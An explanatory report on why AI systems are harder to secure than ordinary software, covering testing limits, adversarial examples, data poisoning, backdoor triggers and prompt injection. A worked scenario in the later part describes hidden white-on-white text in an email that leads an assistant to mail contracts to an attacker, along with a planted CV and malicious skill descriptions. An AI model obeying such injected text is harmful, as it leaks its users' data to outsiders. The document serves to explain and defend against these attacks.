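# Why AI systems are harder to secure: large input spaces, opaque models, random outputs, upstream dependencies and concentrated data

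## How does an AI system differ from ordinary software?

Computer security is the practice of stopping attackers from reading, altering or disabling data and systems without permission. For decades, people have secured ordinary software by reviewing its code, testing it, and rewriting the faulty lines when someone finds a flaw. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are software too, and these practices still apply to them. But developers train an AI system's central component, the model, on data, so it has no lines of code to review or rewrite. This difference, along with the way companies obtain models and connect them to their files, creates some weaknesses that ordinary software does not have and makes several familiar ones worse.

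### Behaviour learned from data

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Nearly all models in current use are neural networks, which are large collections of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Rescorla (2026) describes how they work in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July. The computer processes the input with the first layer of weights, passes the result to the next layer, and repeats this until the last layer produces the output.

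A training program sets the model's weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. Training starts with a fixed structure and weights that are often random. The program runs examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps a very large number of times. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, first goes through pre-training on an enormous body of text, where it learns to predict what comes next. For example, the most likely word after "four score and seven" is "years". These models actually read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples from the intended job, such as sample conversations.

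After training, people can use the model. Engineers call this stage inference, and the model's weights normally stay fixed during it. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software then usually samples, meaning it picks a token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again.

A programmer who wants to keep dangerous attachments out of a mailbox might write a rule that rejects any file whose name ends in ".exe". Anyone can read the rule, notice that a renamed file will get past it, and fix it. A trained filter contains no such rule. Its developers train it on many labelled messages, and whatever it learns about attachments is stored in the same weights as everything else it learns. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) similarly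 contrasts traditional applications, which store information at specific places in memory, with neural networks, which spread it across their weights.

Ordinary software has plenty of bugs, but Rescorla argues that its developers at least try to program the right behaviour directly, so under normal use it mostly does what they expect. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI systems that act on their own, describes a change in what defenders are trying to understand. Engineers can trace the logic of conventional code, but they can only characterise the behaviour of a statistical system. The paper concedes that tracing the logic was already not always possible with conventional software, because security teams routinely defend software that they did not write and cannot fully inspect.

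### The model inside the system

A model on its own only takes in numbers and gives out numbers. An AI system is the model together with the software, data, tools and hardware around it. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a survey from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, Smith and Ingram (2025) stress that the model is a single component of this system. Most of the damage an attacker can do depends on the system as a whole. For example, an attacker who fools a model can do far more harm if the model has access to a bank account than if it only prints text to a screen.

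An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. As Rescorla explains, a program around the model, called the wrapper, runs the tools for it. The wrapper sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. If the model's output contains specially structured text that names a tool, the wrapper runs that tool and returns the result to the model, often without notifying the user. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary reply.

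In a hypothetical but typical case, a company wants an assistant to help its staff with email and documents. Training a capable model from scratch costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, by Rescorla's figures, so the company downloads an existing one from a public hub, a website where developers share models. This base model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may copy its weights. The company fine-tunes it on several thousand old emails and runs the result on its own servers.

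Next the company builds a retrieval index, a searchable store of its contracts, reports and correspondence. In the usual design, as described by the Coalition for Secure AI, software cuts the documents into chunks, and a second, smaller model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A database stores the lists. When someone asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the chunks with the closest numbers, and gives their text to the main model along with the question. Finally, the company gives the assistant tools to read the inbox, search the index and send mail.

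Say an employee types: find what we agreed with the supplier about delivery dates, and send Maria a summary.

1. The wrapper passes the request and the list of tools to the model.
2. The model's output calls for a search, and the wrapper runs it against the retrieval index.
3. The index returns a few passages, perhaps from a contract and from two emails that the supplier wrote.
4. The model produces a summary and a call to the mail tool, and the wrapper sends the message.

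The task in this example is ordinary. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same one to explain what agents are: search recent emails for an event, summarise it and save the summary. But strangers built the base model from text by other strangers, and the supplier's own words went into the model's input at step 3. The set-up could also have several weak points that RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* lists as common, including overly broad permissions, open-weight models run on a company's own machines without strong isolation, and model outputs that flow into other systems unchecked. Using a well-known base model adds a further risk. *Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that an attacker who learns which open model a service is derived from can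 develop an attack on another model with the same parent and then use it against the service.

### Vulnerability, risk and amplifiers

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. Under this definition, an AI system can have a vulnerability even if its code contains no mistakes, and the policy violated can be a rule that nobody thought to write down. The company in the example probably has no written rule against mailing contracts to outsiders merely because an incoming message requests them, but if such a message can get the assistant to send them, that is a vulnerability.

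The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The assistant's attack surface includes the usual points, such as its login page and servers. It also includes each shared document, the hub, the fine-tuning data and the inbox, where anyone can put text.

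Risk combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) calls it a function of the two without fixing the formula; the simplest version multiplies them:

$$\text{risk} = \text{likelihood} \times \text{loss}$$

If an attack has a one in fifty chance of succeeding this year and would cost the company $1 million, the expected loss is $20,000. Doubling the chance raises the expected loss to $40,000, and doubling the cost as well raises it to $80,000. This is why it matters when one system has several properties that make attacks more likely to succeed or more costly.

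A risk amplifier is a property that raises one of these factors without itself being a flaw. It can raise the likelihood in three ways. It can add flaws, as when a company uses outside components that each bring their own. It can hide flaws, so that they survive review and stay in service longer. It can also make exploitation easier, for instance when an attacker only needs to send an email instead of breaking into a server. Other amplifiers raise the loss, as when a single compromised assistant exposes the whole company's files instead of one person's mailbox.

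A model's opacity does harm when it hides a flaw. But NIST cautions that a failure to measure an AI system's risks does not imply that the risks are either high or low.

Amplifiers act on two sorts of weakness, the first of which hardly exists without machine learning. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known one from 2013, in which faint noise added to a photograph of a school bus makes a classifier label it an ostrich. Poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the resulting model behaves. In another of their examples, researchers poisoned a road-sign classifier so that it read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the sign carried a small yellow square. Hidden behaviour of this kind, which appears only with a chosen trigger, is called a backdoor. The agenda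 of an expert workshop in 2022 already included how well existing security processes can cope with such weaknesses.

The second sort predates language models. Attackers were already slipping malicious code into other people's software components and stealing databases. AI systems give them more components to tamper with and fuller databases to steal. The UK government's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* set out to separate vulnerabilities specific to AI from those that traditional software shares. The distinction is useful but imperfect, because poisoned data is a new weakness that arrives through a supplier, as malicious code already did.

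Ordinary cyber attacks also deserve attention, even though they are less novel than attacks on models. Smith and Ingram point out that many published attacks on models rely on calculations with the model's internals and may fail in real-world conditions. An attacker who already has a foothold in the network will often find it more practical to use an ordinary cyber attack on the AI component.

### Five properties, and no agreed list

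Rescorla gives two basic reasons why AI systems are hard to defend. One is that they bring together many parties with cause to distrust each other: the model's provider, the sources of its training data, the customers who use it, the outside data that users feed in, and the external systems it reaches through tools. If any of these misbehaves, the whole system can misbehave. For example, a malicious email can cause an agent that summarises it to send the user's mail to the attacker. This is a case of prompt injection, in which text that a model reads works as an instruction.

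Rescorla's other reason is that even the designers cannot predict what the system will do. Training is imperfect, so behaviour on a new input is uncertain even when it closely resembles the training examples. Many models also respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Good behaviour in testing is therefore little guarantee of good behaviour in use. Rescorla attributes both accidents and deliberate attacks to this unpredictability, although people usually classify the accidents as AI safety problems and the attacks as AI security problems.

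Any large distributed system has parties that don't trust each other. An AI system is harder to secure because it combines such parties with behaviour that goes wrong on certain inputs, so an attacker who controls one input can search for the values that cause a failure.

His two reasons can be split more finely, and one thing added, to give five properties:

- The input space, meaning the set of all inputs that a model can accept, is far too large for anyone to test more than a sliver of it.
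- People cannot read a model as they read code, even with every weight in front of them.
- Outputs can vary between runs, so a request that produced a safe result this morning may produce an unsafe one this afternoon.
- Much of each system consists of upstream dependencies, that is, models, datasets, libraries, tools and services that other people made.
- Valuable data collects in one place, because these systems need a lot of it for training and for answering questions.

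Large input spaces, opaque models and random outputs are aspects of unpredictability, while upstream dependencies follow from the number of parties involved. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) maps a reference set of 48 open-source projects and finds that they rely directly on 4,664 other packages and indirectly on 11,508. GCSCC (2026), a cyber security research centre at Oxford, also found that organisations with their own AI systems increasingly depend on components outside their direct control. Concentrated data is an addition to these two themes. It mostly affects the size of the loss, but it also affects the attacker's motive. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), in guidance with agencies from seven other countries, warns that pooling large amounts of often sensitive data makes AI systems attractive targets.

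Security agencies and researchers have published many lists of this kind, and the lists do not match. The closest to the five properties in this report is an appendix to NIST's 2023 risk framework, which NIST is now revising. Its "new or increased" risks include scale and complexity, opacity, doubts about reproducibility, pre-trained models, data aggregation and the difficulty of deciding what to test. They also include the environmental impact of computing, because the framework covers risk in general and not only attackers. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists a mixture of attacks and properties, namely data poisoning, model obfuscation, indirect prompt injection and differences in data management, and refers readers to NIST's appendix for more. Earlier international guidelines, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) also published, emphasise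 that no human explicitly programmed the rules and that complex supply chains obscure who is responsible for security.

The lists differ partly because they address different questions. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, starts with what happens after someone reports a flaw, so its first point is that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities often fix them only partly and at considerable cost. Christodorescu and colleagues come from systems security, where engineers try to keep the part that everything else must trust small and predictable. In an agent, that part includes the model, which they call "probabilistic and opaque". Their other three difficulties concern how agents operate: the right permissions change with every task, the line between deciding and acting is blurred, and an agent often has to follow instructions it finds while working,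 such as a tool's documentation, to be of any use.

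## Why can testing not cover the input space?

Testers run a program on some inputs and infer how it will behave on the rest, but an attacker needs only one bad input that the testers missed.

### Counting the inputs

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive any of them at each position in a prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, roughly 750 words of English, therefore has

$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$$

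possible forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the model accepts every one and produces an output for it. An image classifier that takes colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels reads three brightness values per pixel, which makes 150,528 values with 256 possible levels each. That gives $256^{150{,}528}$ possible pictures, or about $10^{362{,}500}$. A computer that had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have finished about $4 \times 10^{26}$ of them by now.

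Ordinary programs accept vast numbers of inputs too. A program that opens one-megabyte files has about $10^{2{,}400{,}000}$ possible inputs, far more than the image classifier has, so the number of inputs alone cannot explain why AI models are harder to test.

Ordinary code is easier to test because its branches sort inputs into groups. Suppose a shop's checkout program charges £5 for delivery on orders under £50 and nothing on orders of £50 or more. Thousands of order totals are possible, but the code has only two routes, and anyone who reads it can see that £12.00 and £12.01 take the same one. A tester can try one order from each group, add £49.99 and £50.00 because mistakes tend to occur at the boundaries, and then have good reason to trust the program with the rest.

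Testing every route through a program gets harder as the program grows. Thirty either-or branches in a row can create over a billion routes, and loops add more. For complex programs, testers also use fuzzing, in which a tool feeds the program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes.

Many neural networks have branches of a sort as well. They contain units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once the state of every ReLU (passing on its input or giving zero) is fixed, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But a network with $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ combinations of states. With 300 ReLUs that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and large image classifiers have millions of ReLUs. Nor would a tester recognise what the inputs that produce the same combination have in common. Two photographs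 of the same bus, taken a second apart, can easily produce different combinations.

### Proofs about code and proofs about networks

Formal verification avoids the counting problem because an engineer states a property of the program mathematically, then proves that it holds for every input at once. Until recently this took experts years, so few projects attempted it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

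A fuzz test checks a program only on the inputs that someone tries. In a project that started from existing fuzz tests, Claude's task was to prove that the programs would survive every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs. Each proof establishes that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 MB, which is more than $10^{150{,}000{,}000}$ inputs. The proof checker Rocq verified the proofs mechanically, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The project took a few weeks.

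OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. It also reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Google's OSS-Fuzz, which fuzzes open-source software, already included these libraries, so even ordinary code can still have serious bugs after a lot of automated testing.

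According to EconoTimes, the guarantees hold only for single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory, and they do not rule out other bugs in the same libraries. They are still useful for AI systems because the wrapper around an AI model is ordinary code, but they do not extend to the model itself.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that proving even simple properties of networks with ReLUs, rather than testing for them, is NP-complete. In the worst case, the time every known method needs can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the network. The researchers found that the obvious method, which treats each combination of ReLU states as a separate case, works in practice only on very small networks. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

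Their method, Reluplex, postpones the splitting. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, whose values may temporarily not match the ReLU function while it searches for an input that would break the property. It then corrects the mismatches one at a time and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when correction alone is not enough, so many ReLUs never need splitting.

Katz and colleagues tried it on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took a few readings about the speed and course of two aircraft as input. They proved, for example, that a network would always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was far enough away, and would never report it when the other aircraft was close and on a collision course.

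Those limits date from 2017, and verifiers have improved since. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, but still cites the ACAS Xu result as the sign that the technique could work on real-world networks. Other tools have handled much larger image classifiers, mostly by proving only that no change below a given size alters the label of one particular image. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, gives a statistical guarantee that is also limited to small changes to one input. Such guarantees must be established again for each new image, whereas a proof for one of the 123 libraries covers every file under the size limit.

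The other obstacle is that even a good verifier can only prove a property that someone has stated exactly. "Exits without crashing" has an exact meaning for a compiled program, and so does "the other aircraft is more than a given number of metres away". But nobody knows how to write "this is a school bus" as a condition on 150,528 brightness values, or "this reply helps a burglar" as a condition on a list of tokens.

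### What 3,000 clean tests establish

With no proof available, developers have to rely on samples. Random sampling works better than the size of the input space might suggest. Suppose testers draw $n$ inputs at random from the ones a system meets in normal use, and every output is acceptable. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

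$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tests with no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were 0.1% or higher, fewer than one in twenty sets of 3,000 tests would have no failures.

The size of the input space does not appear in the formula. For the same reason, a poll of a few thousand voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. So if the only concern were accidents under normal use, $10^{5{,}000}$ possible prompts would not be a great obstacle to testing.

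At a failure rate of 0.1%, a service that handles ten million requests a day still fails 10,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers need three million tests without a failure, and someone or something has to judge every output correctly. The bound also holds only while the inputs come from the same source as the tests. If the company's staff start to upload a new kind of document, the old tests no longer support the bound.

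An attacker deliberately breaks that last condition. The rule of three bounds the failure rate for random inputs, but it gives no reason to think that there are no failures. Suppose that one 1,000-token prompt in a trillion makes the company's assistant mail a contract to an outsider. Random testing with 3,000 such prompts has about three chances in a billion of hitting one. Yet there are $10^{4{,}988}$ such harmful prompts, and an attacker who has found one can send it every time. The failure rate for that attacker's messages is 100%, even though the test results were correct for random inputs. A backdoor is an extreme case, because even a million tests will not reveal what the yellow square on the stop sign does if it never appears in the test images.

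Attackers can also search for these inputs systematically. Someone with a copy of an image classifier's weights can calculate, for each brightness value in an image, whether raising or lowering it pushes the model towards a mistake. The attacker changes all the values slightly in those directions, then repeats the process. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but it adjusts the weights to reduce errors, while the attacker adjusts the image to increase them.

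Defenders should run the same search, but a search that finds nothing shows only that one method failed. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in image classifiers. An early defence, adversarial training, added attacked images to the training data. It stopped the simple one-step attack its designers had used, but not attacks with several steps. Later researchers tried compressing images, adding randomness and using special activation functions. In 2018, one group of attackers broke a set of defences from a single conference.

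### How near are the failures?

That record led Shafahi and colleagues to ask whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples. They used the fact that in a space with very many dimensions, almost every point in a region of moderate size lies close to the region's edge.

An image with $n$ brightness values, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the longest possible distance, from all black to all white, is $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388.

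A toy classifier shows the effect. It labels images of random noise "bright" if their average value is above one half and "dark" otherwise. The average of 150,528 random values is typically within about 0.0007 of one half, so shifting every value up or down by that much is usually enough to flip the label. The total distance moved is only about 0.29, and it stays the same for larger images even though the cube's diagonal keeps growing.

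The theorem extends this to every classifier, whatever the shape of its regions. Let $U$ be the highest density that the images of a class reach anywhere in the cube. $U$ is 1 if the images are spread evenly over the whole cube, and large if they are concentrated in a small part of it.

1. The classifier divides the cube into regions, one per label. Choose a class whose region fills at most half of the cube.
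2. All the other regions together fill at least half.
3. Expand those other regions by a distance $\varepsilon$, so that they take in every point within $\varepsilon$ of them. A result known as an isoperimetric inequality guarantees that the expanded set fills at least $1 - e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$ of the cube.
4. The points left over are the safe ones. They have the right label, and no change of size $\varepsilon$ or less can move them to a wrong one. Their total volume is at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$.
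5. The chance that a random image of the class lands among the safe points is at most $U$ times that volume.

So a random image of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The original statement of the theorem has $-2\pi\varepsilon^2$ in the exponent. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino et al., 2026) points out that this is a typo and that the original proof gives the weaker form above.

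If $U = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, then $e^{-\pi}$ is about 0.0432. Dividing by $2\pi$ gives 0.0069, so the probability is at least 99.3%. For the 224 by 224 picture, a distance of 1 is about 0.25% of the diagonal. Spread evenly over the picture, it changes each value by less than one of the 255 steps between black and white, which is too small to see.

The example is less realistic than it looks, because $U = 1$ means that the class is spread evenly over the entire cube. The classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, so it gets at least half of the class's images wrong before anyone attacks. A fairer case is a class spread evenly over its own tenth of the cube. Then $U$ is 10, and the probability at the same distance is still at least 93%. The result for real pictures therefore depends on how large $U$ is for them.

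### Real images do not fill the cube

Shafahi and colleagues doubted that dimension was the main cause. They considered MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, and enlarged the images by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that the bigger digits are no easier to attack, even though doubling the width and height quadruples the number of dimensions. The distance needed to fool every possible classifier doubles, but so does the size of the image, so the distance relative to the image stays the same. In the theorem, the crowding of the data, measured by $U$, grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

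In their experiments, classifiers with ordinary training became easier to fool on the enlarged digits. They attributed this to weak training, since the theorem rules out any fundamental reason for it. They also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Both have ten classes and just over 3,000 dimensions, but the photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The photographs vary more and are less tightly clustered. They concluded that the complexity of the data matters more than the number of dimensions.

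Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested how much geometry could explain the problem. Any imperfect classifier makes mistakes somewhere in the input space, and an attack succeeds if it can push an image into that error region. The researchers searched for an error region at least as large as that of a leading robust classifier of the time, but with as few other images near it as possible. If geometry were the whole explanation, even this region would have been within reach of about as many images as the real classifier's.

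On MNIST, attacks succeeded on 10.7% of images against the real classifier, close to the estimated 8.3% for a classifier whose errors fall in the best-placed region. On CIFAR-10, where attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, the figures were 53.0% and 29.2%. Geometry cannot account for that difference. Mahloujifar and colleagues took it as a reason to keep looking for better classifiers, but they had shown only that a suitable error region exists. Training a network whose mistakes fall there might be far harder, or impossible.

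In the 2026 paper, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the crowding directly, which provides numbers for the theorem. They drew the tightest box they could around all the images of a class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary, and calculated its volume. They expressed the volume as a rate $\lambda$, where the box fills a share $e^{-\lambda n}$ of the cube. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. At the larger size, $n$ is 27,648, so the box fills about $10^{-35{,}000}$ of the cube.

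If a class occupies so little space, $U$ must be at least $e^{\lambda n}$, and this swamps the other term in the bound. Write $\gamma$ for the mean squared change per value, so that $\varepsilon^2 = n\gamma$. The probability of an adversarial example is then at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}\,e^{\,n(\lambda - \pi\gamma)}$$

The bound is useful only when $\pi\gamma$ is about as large as $\lambda$. Real attacks use a $\gamma$ of around 0.0001 or less, which makes $\pi\gamma$ about 0.0003 or less. The formula then gives an enormous negative number, which is uninformative because a probability is always at least zero. With $\lambda$ at 2.91, the bound becomes useful only when the typical value changes by about 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, which amounts to replacing the picture.

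The estimates of $\lambda$ are rough. The method needs more images than dimensions, so the researchers flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered their images to get at least 30,000 per class, barely more than the 27,648 dimensions at the largest size. But the estimates would have to be thousands of times too high for the theorem to apply to these images.

The proof that adversarial examples are inevitable does not apply to crowded data, but this does not show that they can be avoided. An earlier theorem by Pal and colleagues shows that a robust classifier can exist only if the data is crowded. Crowding is sufficient if the classes are also well separated from each other, but nobody has a practical way to check that for natural images.

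### What happens as resolution rises

The theory was inconclusive, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran an experiment. They shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square. Earlier studies had often compared small images of one subject with large images of another, so nobody could tell whether the resolution or the subject made the difference. The experiment used three datasets: 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 AI-generated images that the classifier had to attribute to one of ten image generators.

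For each dataset and image size, they trained four types of network under four conditions: no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression of each input image, and AI denoising of each input image. This produced 192 networks, each trained on a single resolution. They then attacked every network step by step, with full access to its weights, and recorded the smallest change that caused an error on each image the network had originally got right.

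The table gives the change needed to succeed on 90% of those images against the most robust network at each size. The figures are mean squared changes per value, in millionths.

| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 | Overall fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 | 15-fold |
| Food | 315 | 149 | 87 | 57 | 6-fold |
| Image generators | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 22-fold |

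On every dataset, higher resolution made the attack less visible. For the seeds, the typical change to a value fell from about 6.6 brightness steps out of 255 to about 1.7. The effect was strongest for the image generators, perhaps because telling them apart depends on faint cues. The typical change there fell to less than half a step, and saving the image as an ordinary file, which rounds each value to a whole step, might erase some changes that small.

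The figures in the table are changes per value. A 400 by 400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64 by 64 one, so many tiny changes can add up to a larger total distance. Converted into straight-line distance, the figures rise with resolution, by a factor of about 1.6 for the seeds, 2.6 for the food and 1.3 for the image generators. The distance would grow 6.25 times if resolution did not affect the change per value, as with the enlarged digits, and would hardly grow at all if the geometric theorem held with a fixed $U$. The measured growth is between the two but closer to the theorem's prediction, although these images violate the theorem's assumptions.

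Defences still made a large difference. On the food photographs at 400 by 400 pixels, adversarial training raised the change needed to fool one network, ResNet-50, about 33-fold, making it harder to fool than an undefended ResNet-50 at 64 by 64. The high-resolution networks also classified ordinary images more accurately, and could still be more accurate overall when the changes were very small.

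Attackers often want a particular mistake, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit. At 400 by 400 pixels, causing a chosen wrong label required on average between 2.3 and 3.9 times the mean squared change needed to cause any wrong label. The absolute difference between the two shrank as resolution rose, on all three datasets. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved that this difference should vanish as the number of dimensions grows, but that proof, too, assumes a bounded $U$, so it doesn't cover real images either.

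The experiment's figures do not carry over to language models, because it used one family of attacks on three fairly narrow sets of pictures, and text has no counterpart to a change of half a brightness step. Even for images, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the way real image data sits in a high-dimensional space or from the design of neural networks. If the geometry of the data is responsible, no training method will remove the weakness, and it may make sense to give models smaller images wherever accuracy allows. If the networks are responsible, a better design could in principle remove the vulnerability without reducing resolution.

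## Why can text in the input act as an instruction?

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it processes as text, so an attacker may be able to misdirect it with an ordinary sentence in an email, whereas fooling an image classifier requires calculating a pattern of small changes to the pixels. This weakness in language models has been called prompt injection since 2022.

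### One sequence of tokens

When the company's assistant handles a request, the wrapper assembles a single text. The developer's standing instructions usually come first, perhaps including a rule never to send contracts outside the company. The employee's request follows, and then whatever the tools have returned, such as passages from the supplier's emails. Software converts all of this into one sequence of tokens, and the model's probabilities for the next token depend on the whole of it:

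$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{developer's text},\ \text{user's request},\ \text{outside text})$$

The developer wants the outside text only to supply facts. But the network applies the same weights to every token in the sequence, and any token can affect the result. If a call to the mail tool becomes the most likely continuation because of the outside text, the wrapper will probably receive that call.

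Wrappers insert special marker tokens to show where each part of the input begins, and they can stop outsiders from putting those markers in an email. Developers also train the model to follow the text after some markers and treat the text after others as information, but the model learns this only as a tendency. A processor can refuse to run anything from a region of memory marked as data, whatever that region contains. A language model has no such step. The markers make it less likely to follow instructions in outside text, though well-chosen text can still get it to do so.

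The assistant is safe only if the probability of a harmful tool call is negligible for every text an outsider could write. There are far too many such texts to test.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have dealt with data being run as commands before, in an attack called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up a customer's orders by pasting the name a visitor types into a line of SQL. A visitor can type text that ends the name early and continues with more SQL, and the database will run the addition as part of the command. Attackers have used SQL injection to copy or alter entire databases.

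Parameterised queries solve the problem. The program sends the database a query with a blank where the name belongs, and sends the name separately. The database determines the query's structure without using the name, so nothing the visitor types can change what the query does.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the NCSC, David C argues that the resemblance between the two attacks misleads people who know web security, because it suggests that a similar cure exists. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers had a real distinction to enforce. A language model only predicts the next token. Developers try to detect injected text, mark which text is data, and train models to prioritise real instructions over instruction-like text in the data. David C thinks these methods all try to impose a distinction that the technology does not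 have, and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable as SQL injection is.

He suggests treating the model as a *confused deputy*, a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing its higher ones. Engineers can normally fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage instead. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after websites had widely come to depend on databases but before most had protected them.

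This argument shows that current models do not guarantee the separation between instructions and data. It does not show how often attacks succeed, because a model's learned tendency to keep the two separate may be weak or very strong.

### A hostile email

In the earlier example, an employee asked the assistant to send Maria a summary of the agreed delivery dates. Suppose one of the emails about those dates came from an attacker posing as the supplier. The attacker wrote an ordinary message and added a paragraph below it, in white text on a white background, with instructions for the assistant to forward recent contracts to an outside address.

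The employee never sees the paragraph. The search tool returns the email because it mentions delivery dates, and the wrapper adds its full text to the sequence. If the attack works, the model's next output is a call to the mail tool with the contracts attached. The wrapper checks that the call is correctly formatted and runs it. The mail server checks that the employee's account is allowed to send mail and sends the message. The assistant may then write Maria's summary as usual, so nobody notices the attack. The attacker needed no password, and all the ordinary code worked as its programmers intended.

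Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same kind of attack. It adds that the attacker need not pick a victim, since one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed.

### Who can write to the model?

A chatbot without tools or documents reads only what its developer and its user have written. Each new connection lets more people in:

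- With an inbox, anyone who knows an employee's address can supply input.
- With a retrieval index, so can the author of every stored document. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's system to approve it.
- With a web browser, so can anyone who publishes a page or leaves a comment on one. The text does not have to arrive as text, since some agents read pages from screenshots.
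- With other tools, so can the people who run the services behind them, and everyone whose words those services pass on, such as strangers who send calendar invitations.

Tools also come with documentation, which the model reads. Rescorla explains that this lets developers add a tool to an agent without changing the model. It also lets the tool's author put words in front of the model before anyone has used the tool. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) studies a newer kind of add-on called a skill, a packaged workflow that people share. According to the paper, an agent chooses a skill by its description and the permissions it requests, without seeing the steps inside. A digital signature can confirm who published the skill and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't show how the description will affect a model.

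Rescorla concludes that a system's behaviour becomes untrustworthy as soon as it reads potentially malicious input, and he counts any input from a third party as potentially malicious. By that standard, the company's assistant is untrustworthy for most of the time it is in use.

### How often do the attacks work?

Developers and outside testers now regularly check AI agents by placing an attack in material they will read during a task. They record the attack success rate, which here is the share of attempts in which the agent follows the injected instruction.

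Gray Swan, a security company, worked with British and American government institutes and several model developers to build a widely shared test. The company holds public competitions in which people write injection attacks against leading models. It selected 1,804 of these attacks that worked well across different models. They cover 37 scenarios and are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money.

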